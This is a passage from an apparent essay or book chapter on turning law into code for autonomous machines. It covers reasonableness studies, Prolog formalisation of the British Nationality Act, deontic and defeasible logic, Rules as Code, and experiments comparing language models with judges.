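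English judges have sometimes taken this view. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricketer hit a ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground perhaps six times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent because the risk was so small. Lord Reid thought the court should consider how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. In his view, if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

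The rights view has its own difficulty, because all driving endangers somebody. Lord Reid had to separate substantial risks from trivial ones, and he had no formula for it. The burden of taking precautions probably sometimes influences where people draw that line. A 10 km/h speed limit everywhere would save many lives, but few defenders of pedestrians' rights demand one. Programming the rights view would therefore require a threshold for acceptable risk, and choosing that threshold is as much a moral decision as putting a price on a death.

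### What people mean by "reasonable"

One defence of the Hand formula is that jurors weigh costs against risks intuitively. Researchers have tested this by asking people what they consider reasonable.

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked more than 200 people about thirteen matters that might come before a court, such as how many weeks late a builder finishes a project. He predicted that the amount people called reasonable would fall between the amounts they thought average and ideal, and the results supported this prediction. Someone who thinks builders usually finish six weeks late but should ideally finish on time might call a three-week delay reasonable. On this account, the reasonable person behaves somewhat better than most people, but not perfectly.

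Jaeger (2021) tested the influence of cost directly. His 99 participants read about four accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether 90 per cent or 10 per cent of people normally took it, and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants' answers gave each defendant a negligence score on a 21-point scale. The average score was 15.3 when most people took the precaution and 10.3 when few did. Making the precaution cheap raised the score by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of cost, but common practice clearly mattered more.

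This conflicts with judges' long-held view that custom is only evidence of what is reasonable. Hand took that view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable, writing that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Jurors who think as Jaeger's participants did might not have held them liable. Tobia's results reduce the conflict, since people who are drawn towards the ideal as well as the average can sometimes condemn what a whole industry does.

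Tobia (2026) reviews the evidence in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and concludes that it counts against equating reasonableness with either intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral standard, and favours a mixture of what people do and what they should do. Baumgartner and Kneer place more weight on what people should do. They used machine learning to study uses of "reasonable" in a large collection of texts, and found that most were evaluative, expressing approval rather than only describing something. The two findings are compatible, because someone may call a price reasonable to praise it while judging it against the usual price. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, argue that the concept has a common core across languages and legal systems, contrary to the usual assumption that it is a loose term with a different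 meaning in each.

Psychologists have also found that people judge the same decision less reasonable when it ends badly. Jurors in negligence cases see only decisions that ended badly, although the person or machine could not have known the outcome when deciding. An engineer who wants a car to satisfy a jury would therefore have to allow for hindsight as well as the standard the jurors think they are applying.

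Relying on common practice is also a problem for new machines. The first company to run driverless taxis in a city can't point to an established practice among similar companies. Jurors may compare its cars with human drivers, but that comparison doesn't help them judge some of the company's choices, such as how often to update the software.

### Asking language models what is reasonable

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could supply the same judgements. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three studies of human judgement, including Jaeger's, with several models and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Arbel gave the models personas, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. Each judgement was made in a fresh session, because a model that saw two versions of a story together might have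 worked out which difference was being tested.

All but one of the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as people had. Legal textbooks emphasise cost, so a model that had only memorised them would probably have done the opposite. But the models exaggerated both effects. Common practice changed their scores by 9.7 points, about twice the human figure, and cost changed them by 4.4 points, about four times the human figure. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at measuring how much it matters. He suggests that judges consult them roughly as they consult dictionaries, and remain free to disagree. That could work for a judge, but a car that has to calculate how much to slow down needs an accurate measure of how much each factor matters.

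In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about quantities to 500 people and 26 models, the newest from 2025. About half of the people said what amount was reasonable, as the models did, and the rest said what amount was ideal. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions about reasonable amounts.

| What is the reasonable amount? | People | Models |
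|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a car manufacturer spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgements fairly well overall, but that seems too generous given the ninefold difference on detention. They also found that the models' answers often favoured governments and companies, and were slightly closer to those of men, white people, and older and more educated people. They consider these patterns preliminary because they did not design the questions to detect bias.

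The models' answers also varied far less than people's did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. The models may have been reproducing actual rules. Californian law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, and American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. If so, their answers came from the law in these cases, whereas in Arbel's experiment their answers had matched ordinary people's views rather than the textbooks. A user who sees only the number cannot tell whether it reflects the law or ordinary opinion.

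The question about car safety has no such rule behind it, as far as is generally known, yet the models' answers still clustered around 5 per cent, while people's answers spread widely around 15. The question was very short and gave no details about the manufacturer or its cars, so neither figure is a sensible legal standard. But a manufacturer that relied on these models would almost always have got the answer that a third of what the typical participant expected was enough.

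## Writing law as a program

Formalisation is a way of making a computer apply law that predates language models. A coder rewrites the legal text in a logic or programming language, and the computer derives answers from it step by step. The rules are visible to anyone who wants to check them, whereas a language model can give an answer about what is reasonable without showing a rule to check. In 1957 the American lawyer Layman Allen recommended using logic to draft laws, but the approach became popular mainly because of a British program from the 1980s.

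### A child called Peter

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They chose this act partly because it was fairly self-contained and so new that courts had not yet interpreted it. They wanted to test the method and never meant officials to use the program.

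Section 1(1) deals with children born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force. It makes such a child a British citizen if either parent, at the time of the birth, was a British citizen or was "settled" in the country. The coder begins by separating the conditions:

1. The child was born in the United Kingdom.
2. The birth took place on or after 1 January 1983, when the act came into force.
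3. Somebody was the child's mother or father.
4. On the date of birth, that parent was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

The coder then writes the conditions as clauses. In a simplified notation, where X is the child, Z the parent and D the date of birth, they look like this:

```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X) and
    birth_date(X, D) and
    D >= 1 January 1983 and
    parent(Z, X) and
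    qualifies(Z, D)

qualifies(Z, D) if citizen_on(Z, D)
qualifies(Z, D) if settled_on(Z, D)
```

The last two lines express the "or", since a parent who satisfies either of them qualifies.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from the question. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches, tries to establish each condition, and prompts the user only for facts that no rule supplies. The user enters William as Peter's father, so the program must establish whether William was a citizen on the day Peter was born. Section 11 generally gave British citizenship to people who, just before the act came into force, were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies (an older status) and had the right to live in Britain under the Immigration Act 1971. The user confirms that William met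 both conditions and that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship. The program then answers that Peter is a citizen, and can display the rules it used.

One of the facts about William, his right to live in Britain, was a legal conclusion that depended on the 1971 act. The researchers had not formalised that act, so the program accepted what the user entered.

The clauses above were also too simple. Section 1(3) covers only people who did not become citizens under the two subsections before it, so the program had to record how and when each person became a citizen. Under section 50 a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but section 47 let a child become legitimate if the parents married later. The coders therefore had to add a date to parenthood and revise every rule that mentioned a parent.

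Sergot and colleagues compare this trial and error to choosing axioms in mathematics. A mathematician can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms, but has no equally rigorous way to prove that the axioms are the right ones. Similarly, a programmer can verify that Prolog draws the correct conclusions from the clauses, but someone has to read the act to judge whether the clauses match it.

### "Settled" and "unless the contrary is shown"

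Under section 50, people are "settled", roughly, if they are ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom and immigration law sets no limit on how long they may stay. A coder can easily write a rule with these two conditions, but then has to work out what "ordinarily resident" means. The phrase is older than the act. In December 1982, in a case about student grants, the House of Lords held that people are ordinarily resident where they live voluntarily and for a settled purpose, as part of the regular order of their life for the time being.

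Suppose a woman with a permanent right to stay in Britain works in Dubai for seven months a year and gives birth in London. The coder could make the program ask the user whether she is ordinarily resident, but that leaves the difficult judgment to the user. Or the coder could set a minimum number of months, which neither the act nor the House of Lords did.

The phrase "unless the contrary is shown" caused a stranger problem. It appears in section 1(2), which concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law treats such a baby as having been born there to a parent who qualifies. Prolog handles the word "not" with a shortcut called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. This is usually sensible for exceptions. If nothing shows that Peter renounced his citizenship, the program can assume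 he did not. But applied throughout section 1(2), it goes wrong:

1. Nobody knows who the baby's parents are.
2. The program therefore cannot prove that the baby has a parent who qualifies.
3. By negation as failure, it concludes that the baby has no such parent.
4. It takes this conclusion as showing the contrary.
5. It therefore does not make the baby a citizen.

Section 1(2) was written for cases like this baby's. Sergot and colleagues noticed that failing to prove that a parent qualifies is different from proving that neither parent does. They rewrote the condition so that the contrary is shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies, and left the user to establish the parents' status.

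The coders also had to decide when the baby becomes a citizen. They thought the act implied the date of birth, but used the date of discovery because the birth date might be unknown. If the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the program would withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The act has no provision for this, and the drafters do not seem to have thought of it. A court might hesitate to take citizenship away from a ten-year-old, but the program would do it as soon as someone entered the new facts.

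Sergot and colleagues nonetheless found less imprecision and ambiguity than they had expected, and could usually identify the intended meaning without much difficulty. For vague phrases like "good character", they let the program give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". An official can then look into Peter's character, but if a car's program answers that crossing the line is lawful if reasonable, the car still has to decide whether to cross.

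### Duties that arise from breaking a duty

The program's main job was to work out who has a certain status. Traffic law mostly tells people what they must, may or must not do, and the logic of these ideas is called deontic logic. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951. If O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, the other two ideas follow from it:

- *p* is prohibited if its opposite is obligatory: O(not *p*).
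- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: not O(not *p*).

The O is needed because people break rules. If a programmer entered "cars stop at red lights" as a plain fact, recording a car that drove through a red light would create a contradiction. With "O(cars stop at red lights)", the program can treat the same event as a violation.

The standard version of deontic logic assumes that nobody can be obliged both to do something and not to do it. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this assumption causes trouble when breaking one duty gives rise to another. His example was about a man who ought to help his neighbours, but the puzzle also works with an invented traffic code:

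1. A car must not stop on this road: O(not *stop*).
2. It must be the case that if a car does not stop, its hazard lights are off: O(if not *stop*, then not *lights*).
3. If a car does stop, it must have its hazard lights on: if *stop*, then O(*lights*).
4. This car has stopped: *stop*.

Lines 1 and 2 together imply that the lights must be off, while lines 3 and 4 imply that they must be on. The logic does not allow both, so a sensible traffic code counts as contradictory. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program could then derive that the car must reverse. A driver would understand that she should not have stopped but that, now that she has, she should put her lights on.

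An autonomous machine needs a solution because many duties apply only after something has gone wrong. A driver who has hit a cyclist, for example, must stop and may have to help. Some logicians attach each duty to the circumstances in which it applies, so that the duty to keep the lights off does not apply to a car that has stopped. In 2006 Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo instead proposed arranging duties in a chain. For the stopped car, the chain would be "do not stop; failing that, put the lights on". A car that has stopped with its lights on has still broken the rule against stopping, but has made up for it in the way the code requires. Logicians have not agreed on the best solution, but a programmer needs only one that works for the code in question. Rules that involve time, such as "give way until the junction is clear", also need temporal logic, which deals with before, after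 and until.

### Deciding which rule wins

Legislators often write a general rule and add the exceptions elsewhere. Defeasible logic, which the American philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, has the same structure. The coder writes each rule separately and then ranks the rules that can conflict. Britain's rule on solid white lines makes a small example, with a police officer added:

| Rule | Conditions | Conclusion |
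|---|---|---|
| A | The line is solid | The car must not cross |
| B | The line is solid, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the road is clear | The car may cross |
| C | A police officer signals the car to stay where it is | The car must not cross |

The coder ranks C above B, and B above A. A conclusion holds if at least one rule whose conditions are met supports it and every such rule against it loses to a higher-ranked one.

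Suppose a van blocks the lane and the road is clear. Rules A and B both apply, and B ranks higher, so the car may cross. Then an officer raises her hand. C now applies and outranks B, so the car must stay. In classical logic, adding a fact can never remove a conclusion, but here a new fact removes the permission even though no rule has changed. If the coder had forgotten to rank A and B, the program would have reached neither conclusion before the officer raised her hand.

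Lawyers traditionally rank a specific rule above a general one, a later law above an earlier one, and a higher authority above a lower one. The first of these maxims explains why B prevails over A. But the maxims can conflict, as when a later statute is general and an earlier one is specific, and the coder then needs a legal opinion about which should prevail. Waymo's conflict between the double line and the duty not to obstruct traffic is similarly hard to resolve, because neither rule is obviously an exception to the other. Waymo's engineers could use defeasible logic to record which rule they put first, but they would still have to decide that themselves.

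Someone still has to write each exception. With only these three rules, a car would stay behind a burning vehicle if a distant cyclist meant the road was not quite clear.

### Rules as Code

Many governments now call this kind of work Rules as Code. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* reports that the term has no settled definition, and quotes an OECD working paper that defines it broadly as drafting rules in languages that computers can use. In some projects, drafters write the code alongside the text of a law so that they can test the policy and find gaps before the law takes effect. In others, officials publish code for companies to build into their own systems, or use it themselves to calculate what people owe.

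In *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth (2021) uses the older name computational law for the automation of legal reasoning. His leading example is TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their tax returns. The user enters figures, and the program works out the tax and fills in the forms. He also describes Portico, a prototype that checks building designs against planning and building codes. When it rejects a design, it can explain why, for example by comparing the building's shadow line with the one the code allows.

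In France, Denis Merigoux and his colleagues at Inria, the national computing research institute, designed Catala, a programming language for statutes. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code for each article directly under its text. Catala has built-in support for general rules and exceptions, so the code can follow the order of the statute. When the team coded the rules for French family benefits, they found an error in the official calculator. Some of the researchers had also worked on the tax administration's income tax program, which used a much older language, and the administration has since explored replacing that language with Catala. The Dutch tax administration uses RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that is precise enough for a computer to process.

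Surden argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others. Tax and benefits law is mostly at the determinate end. The statutes consist largely of rules, and most of the facts needed to apply them are already on payslips and birth certificates. Millions of people need the same calculation, so by Kaplow's reasoning it is worth paying someone to write it out carefully. The office responsible also has days to produce an answer and can refund the money if it makes a mistake.

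These advantages did not prevent Australia's Robodebt scandal. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used an automated scheme to look for benefit overpayments. The correct benefit depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often took their annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $52,000 in six months of work, and then lived on benefits for six months, would appear to have earned $2,000 a fortnight while unemployed. The government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in 2019 that this method gave it no lawful basis for a debt. The calculation was easy to automate, but it did not produce the figure that the law required. Although money could repair these mistakes, the government took years to repair them.

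### Giving the same law to different coders

If formalising a law only meant copying out what it already contains, two competent coders would write programs that gave the same answers. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and three academics from West Point, the American military academy, tested this with speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they gave third-year computer science students at West Point speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with a list of the speed limits on the route. The students had two weeks to write programs that issued mock tickets.

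According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the drive lasted about an hour, and 52 programmers took part, each working alone. The researchers asked one group to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The main difficulty was how to count offences. If a sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends five minutes at two miles an hour over the limit, the programmer can treat the 300 readings as 300 offences or as one. A programmer who allows a small tolerance, as most police officers do, will count none. Legislators had no need to settle this when an officer with a speed gun measured each car once. The car also went over the limit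 on hills when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit. The written specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences between programs.

The researchers then asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

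These were students without legal training, so professionals might have differed less. They also disagreed mostly about how many tickets to issue, which matters for automated policing but hardly at all for a driverless car. The car can stay a little below the limit, which satisfies every reading of the law and adds a minute or two to the trip. This works only where the strictest reading is practical to follow. If a van is blocking the lane, that reading could leave the car waiting for hours.

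*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) concludes that governments should deliberately keep some inefficiency in automated enforcement, because people are better at considering context and inefficiency protects citizens from perfect enforcement. However, a driver stopped by a prejudiced officer might prefer automated enforcement.

Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley ran a similar experiment in Australia with people who did have legal training, and published the first results in 2021. Over two weeks, the participants separately encoded the same provisions of the Copyright Act 1968 in a language based on defeasible and deontic logic. Their rules became considerably more similar after they agreed on a common list of basic terms, which the researchers call atoms, but they still made different choices about what the provisions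 meant and how finely to divide them. One coder might treat "fair dealing for research" as a single condition, while another splits it into a fair dealing and a research purpose. Splitting it allows the computer to reuse the research condition elsewhere, but the coder is then assuming that a court would consider the two questions separately.

Legal training and shared terms help, but agreement between coders is only indirect evidence that they are right. If they settle on a mistaken definition at the start, all their programs will contain it. Witt and her colleagues therefore distinguish checking that the code is technically valid from checking that it matches the meaning a court would give the statute.

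Researchers still lack a standard method for translating legal text into code. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, call formalising law one of the oldest goals of their field, but write that many problems remain unsolved, including how to do the translation.

### Questions that no program can always answer

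Some critics have tried to prove that machines cannot follow moral or legal rules reliably however well people code them. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base such an argument on the halting problem, a famous result from the 1930s. Some programs stop and others run for ever, and no program can tell correctly, in every case, which of the two will happen. The proof is short:

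1. Suppose a program called Checker could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text.
3. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker predicts that it will stop, it runs for ever, and if Checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.
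5. Checker is therefore wrong about Contrary, so no program can do what step 1 supposed.

Englert and colleagues apply this to a railway. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a set of points and hands over the complete code. A robot must detain her if any input would make the software send a trolley towards workers on the track, and must otherwise let her go. A right answer always exists, and the robot has all the information that determines it, but no program can find that answer for every piece of software she might have written.

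Englert and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the software must always finish quickly. For any program B, the engineer could write software that reads an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of B, and sends the trolley at the workers only if B stops within those steps. Every run is short, but a deadly input exists if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

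Englert and colleagues conclude from this that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally even when a morally right choice is available, and that the result makes a strong case for banning them. The mathematics is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. As they acknowledge, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial. They also don't claim that a human guard would do better. Despite the theorem, a car can calculate whether its planned path over the next five seconds crosses a line, because that calculation has a fixed length.

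The theorem also does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers can write programs in a restricted style that makes such proofs possible, and a regulator can refuse any program that comes without one. The regulator will sometimes refuse a harmless program, but this is far less serious than locking up an innocent engineer. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend requiring manufacturers to supply proofs that a computer can check. The theorem would apply equally to a robot inspecting a bank's software, so the case for banning weapons in particular needs a different argument.

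A question can also have a computable answer that takes too long to find. In "Business Process Regulatory Compliance Is Hard" (2015), Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Pierre Kelsen considered a company procedure with branches, such as the steps for approving a loan, and a set of duties that arise when certain conditions hold. They showed that deciding whether every possible way of carrying out the procedure complies with the duties is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find one or rule it out quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A procedure with 30 independent yes-or-no choices can run in more than a billion ways, and ten more choices multiply that by about a thousand.

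The difficulty depends heavily on what one is checking. A single run that has already happened is easy to check. Colombo Tosatto and Governatori later helped develop a fast method for checking every run of a procedure, provided the procedure has no loops and each part of a duty is one simple statement. Drawing conclusions in basic defeasible logic is also fast, because the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

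The hard version of the problem mainly affects a manufacturer who wants to prove in advance that a car will never break the law, whatever sequence of events it meets. A moving car has a much smaller task, because it only compares a few hundred possible manoeuvres over the next few seconds. It can still break the law if the violation lies further ahead than it calculates, as when it lawfully enters a junction and then cannot leave.

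### One reading for everybody

Diver wrote his chapter for a research project led by Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels. The project's main worry about coded law is that people lose the chance to contest what the rules mean, a problem unrelated to computing limits. Diver argues that legal rules written in ordinary language are useful partly because people have to interpret them in light of the circumstances, and anyone affected can argue for a different interpretation. Code that executes itself takes effect before anyone else can interpret the rule, so the programmer's interpretation applies to everyone. Diver calls a system in which citizens can contest what the rules mean "legality", and one in which they simply have to comply "legalism".

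He thinks that some approaches to coded law could strengthen legal protection, but he grows more concerned as code moves from helping people find and draft laws towards replacing the text and enforcing itself. He also warns that a benefits calculator with no legal authority can shape the law in practice if people treat its results as correct. Something like this may already happen with tax. Harry Surden, whose work on determinacy came up earlier, commented on the speeding experiment at the conference where the researchers presented it. According to Robohub, he said that TurboTax involves many judgements about the law, which the American tax authority accepts more or less without question.

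Supporters of coded law have a modest reply and a bolder one. The modest one comes from Matthew Waddington, whom Diver quotes. He suggests that computers already handle law in various mundane ways and that Rules as Code could make them more helpful to people, but that it is not really about automating legal decisions. He wants coders to keep their work traceable to the legislation and not to add their own assumptions about procedure. This answers Diver well when a clerk uses the program, because the clerk can still disagree with it, but it doesn't help the designer of an autonomous machine, which acts without a clerk.

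Genesereth makes a bolder reply, comparing coded law to Newton's mechanics, which is strictly speaking wrong but works for nearly everything people do. He accepts that a word like "vehicle" has no precise boundary and that there are too many exceptions to list, but courts can deal with the occasional failure. He imagines coded law as a friendly police officer in the back seat who tells the driver about speed limits and illegal U-turns.

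That comparison is convincing for advice, which a driver can ignore, and for tax, where a court can order a refund. It is weaker for a driverless car, because a court that rejects the manufacturer's reading of the law after a fatal collision will protect future pedestrians but can't reverse the death.

A human driver also has to act on one interpretation of the law without a hearing first, so this alone isn't enough reason to object to a coded car. The more serious problem is that one company chooses the interpretation months ahead for thousands of cars, and other people can't easily see or dispute its choice. The speeding researchers recommended that the code of automated enforcement systems be open to examination. If a manufacturer published its rule for passing stopped vehicles in the same way, lawyers could challenge it before anyone was hurt. But if the car's behaviour comes from a trained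 network, its code may contain no such rule to publish.

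## Language models as readers of law

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then trained further to follow instructions. It contains no list of legal rules either. A user can give it section 50 of the British Nationality Act, describe the woman who works in Dubai for seven months a year, and ask whether she is ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom. The Prolog program needed its user to answer that question. The model will answer it, probably discussing her home and her job, although no coder has defined "ordinarily resident" for it.

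The drawback is that nobody can be sure a language model's answer is correct. Anyone who accepts the clauses and facts in the Prolog program must accept its conclusion that Peter is a citizen, but a language model's answer does not follow from the statute in that way. The model may be right almost every time, but its makers cannot prove this in advance, and the reasons it prints may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

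The language model also has no fixed reading of the statute, whereas a Prolog program applies the same clauses until someone edits them. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in the question's wording can change the answer. The company that runs the model may also replace it with a newer version overnight.

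Models are still impressive at much of what lawyers do. Stanford researchers had sixteen American law professors write 40 questions for contracts courses and rate the answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from models. The professors rated the models' answers higher, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026). At the University of Maryland, OpenAI's o3 model took the professors' final exams in 2025 and earned grades from B to A+ on the same curve as the students. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that the newer GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better a year later, and may have done worse, although o3's lower grades had left room for improvement.

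Exams and tutoring mostly reward a clear, accurate account of the law, while a judge also has to decide who wins. Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, and Shivam Saran ran two experiments comparing language models with judges at that task.

### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment reused one from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which 32 American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Kloehn altered the case papers to make four versions, varying separately whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. Law professors predicted that precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character, but the judges responded much more to his character.

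In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal used in the original experiment, which they say included 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the original experiment had behaved the same way.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model's decisions more like a judge's. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Neither approach worked. The model's answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

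They also published a summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited. It suggests that GPT-4o's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. The experiment cannot show that, because it tested one model on one case, and the later stages of training could equally have produced the behaviour. Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4o, among other models, responds to a rule's purpose, so a model can take purpose into account even if it ignores how sympathetic a defendant is.

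The human sample is also small, with 32 judges split among four versions of the case, or about eight per version. Spamann and Kloehn called the precedent weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law.

### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute, in which two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, one sues the other, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave a fictitious case of this kind to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it. The researchers varied whether the parties lived in Kansas and had the accident in Nebraska or the reverse, and which side was more sympathetic.

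Each judge imagined hearing the case in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, usually the home state of both people if they share one.

Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 and other models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 followed the law every time.

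| | Wyoming | South Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Rule | Standard |
| State whose law should apply | Where the accident happened | Usually where both people live |
| Judges who followed the law | About 77% | Under 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The two columns for the judges cover only about thirty judges each, though the gap between them looks large. Klerman and Spamann (2021), a draft, described the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do as "stronger" than the evidence that law matters at all. The abstract of the 2022 version described the evidence for both claims as "at best weak".

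GPT-5's perfect score calls for some caution too. The draft had been public since 2021, so the case could have been in the model's training data. Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories for their experiment to avoid this problem. Choosing between two states' laws is also a technical question with a fairly clear answer, the kind a federal judge would often ask a clerk to research.

### Error or equity

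Posner and Saran followed Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives. The judges' departures could therefore be mistakes or something like Aristotle's equity.

Some evidence favours equity. Klerman and Spamann report in a draft paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who thinks a cap leaves an injured person with too little might well look for a way to avoid applying it.

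But equity doesn't explain the South Dakota results. The judges had only two states to choose from, and they followed the law slightly less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, explain that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to apply the old rule about the place of the accident. This looks more like habit than justice, because the researchers had varied the place of the accident, so the old rule did not consistently lead to the fairer result. They found some bias towards plaintiffs under both tests, but none towards the more sympathetic side.

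Sympathy influenced the judges in the war-crimes appeal, but it is hard to call this equity either. Aristotle's judge asks what the legislator would have said about the case. Someone drafting a law on war crimes might allow remorse to reduce a sentence, but would be unlikely to make a legal question depend on whether the defendant was likeable. A judge who can be swayed by sympathy may also be harsher on people from a group the judge dislikes.

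Posner and Saran, quoted in a column by Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, argue that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, since they can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Norton also quotes their argument that because GPT-4o decided much as the students did, it must be worse than professional judges unless students are better judges than professionals. This does not follow, because professionals may be better judges overall, through skill at running a trial or spotting a lying witness, and still be worse than students at following a precedent.

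To tell equity from error, researchers would need to mix cases like *Riggs*, in which the rule gives an appalling result, with cases in which it gives an acceptable one. A good judge would depart from the rule only in the first kind. *JusticeAxis* (2026) is a step towards such a test. It places a judgment on a scale from rigid rule application to ungrounded discretion and scores it against three reference judgments written by lawyers, so a model can fail by being too strict or too free. Models of different sizes failed in different ways.

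### What "landscaping" means

Asking a language model what a word means is a more modest use of it in court than having it decide a whole case. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co* (2024), an Alabama landscaper had put an in-ground trampoline in a customer's garden, and a child was hurt on it. His insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only landscaping, which the insurer thought did not include installing a trampoline. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether the insurer was right. Judge Kevin Newsom studied dictionaries and photographs of the trampoline, then asked ChatGPT whether installing it was landscaping, and the answer was yes.

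The court decided the case on another ground, because the landscaper had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment. Newsom nevertheless wrote a separate opinion recommending that judges consider language models as one aid to finding ordinary meaning. He reasoned that the models learn from an immense amount of ordinary language, take context into account, and cost very little to use. A dictionary lists several meanings of "landscaping" but does not show which one a policyholder would have had in mind. Kieffaber (2026) compares the opinion to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and praises Newsom for being the first federal judge to put the idea in writing.

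Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had made a fuller case for using language models to interpret contracts, which they called "generative interpretation". One of their examples was whether "flood" in an insurance policy covered water that escaped when levees failed after Hurricane Katrina. Lawyers can argue over such a word using dictionaries, expert linguists and searches of huge text collections. Arbel and Hoffman argued that a model could give a court a comparable answer in minutes and indicate how ambiguous the word was, which would help people who cannot afford the experts.

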